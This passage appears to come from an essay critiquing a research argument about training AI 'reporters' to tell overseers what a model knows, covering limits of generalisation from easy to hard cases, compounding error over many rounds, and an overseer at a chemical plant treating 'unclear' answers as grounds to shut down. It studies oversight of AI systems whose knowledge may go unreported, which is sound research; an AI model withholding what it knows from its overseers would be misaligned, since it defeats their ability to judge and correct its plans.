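- Always reaching one more case doesn't mean reaching them all. Suppose the task is to recognise essays about astrology, and each new reporter can handle essays with one more blank space at the end. It improves for ever without learning to judge a single harder essay.
- The argument assumes that a suitable predictor exists at every stage, which is a very strong assumption if the later cases include ones where the question no longer has a clear meaning.
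- Labels that a reporter produces can't add information that was not already in the original labels and the assumptions built into the method. The researchers agreed, but replied that nobody knows how much those contain.
- No real reporter is perfectly safe. If each round has one chance in a thousand of introducing a false "yes", independently of the others, a thousand rounds have a 63 per cent chance of introducing at least one. A sensible method would become less confident as it moved away from the easy cases, and the paradox would disappear.

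The first and last objections seem decisive against the claim that a little safe generalisation implies a great deal of it. The mirror-image dog example is still a good warning that, whatever the method, labels from familiar cases may not determine the right label for an unfamiliar one. A reporter could output "unclear" in such cases, and an AI could choose plans whose outcomes are clear. If the overseer at the chemical plant is confident that shutting down is safe, she could treat "unclear" as a reason to do so, at a cost of £20,000 each time.

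Recognising that the dog is an unclear case may require knowing what people want from a dog. But the owner could also ask whether the dog will be alive in a month. That is a narrow question about a consequence she understands, and an honest AI that had worked out the chemistry would say no.
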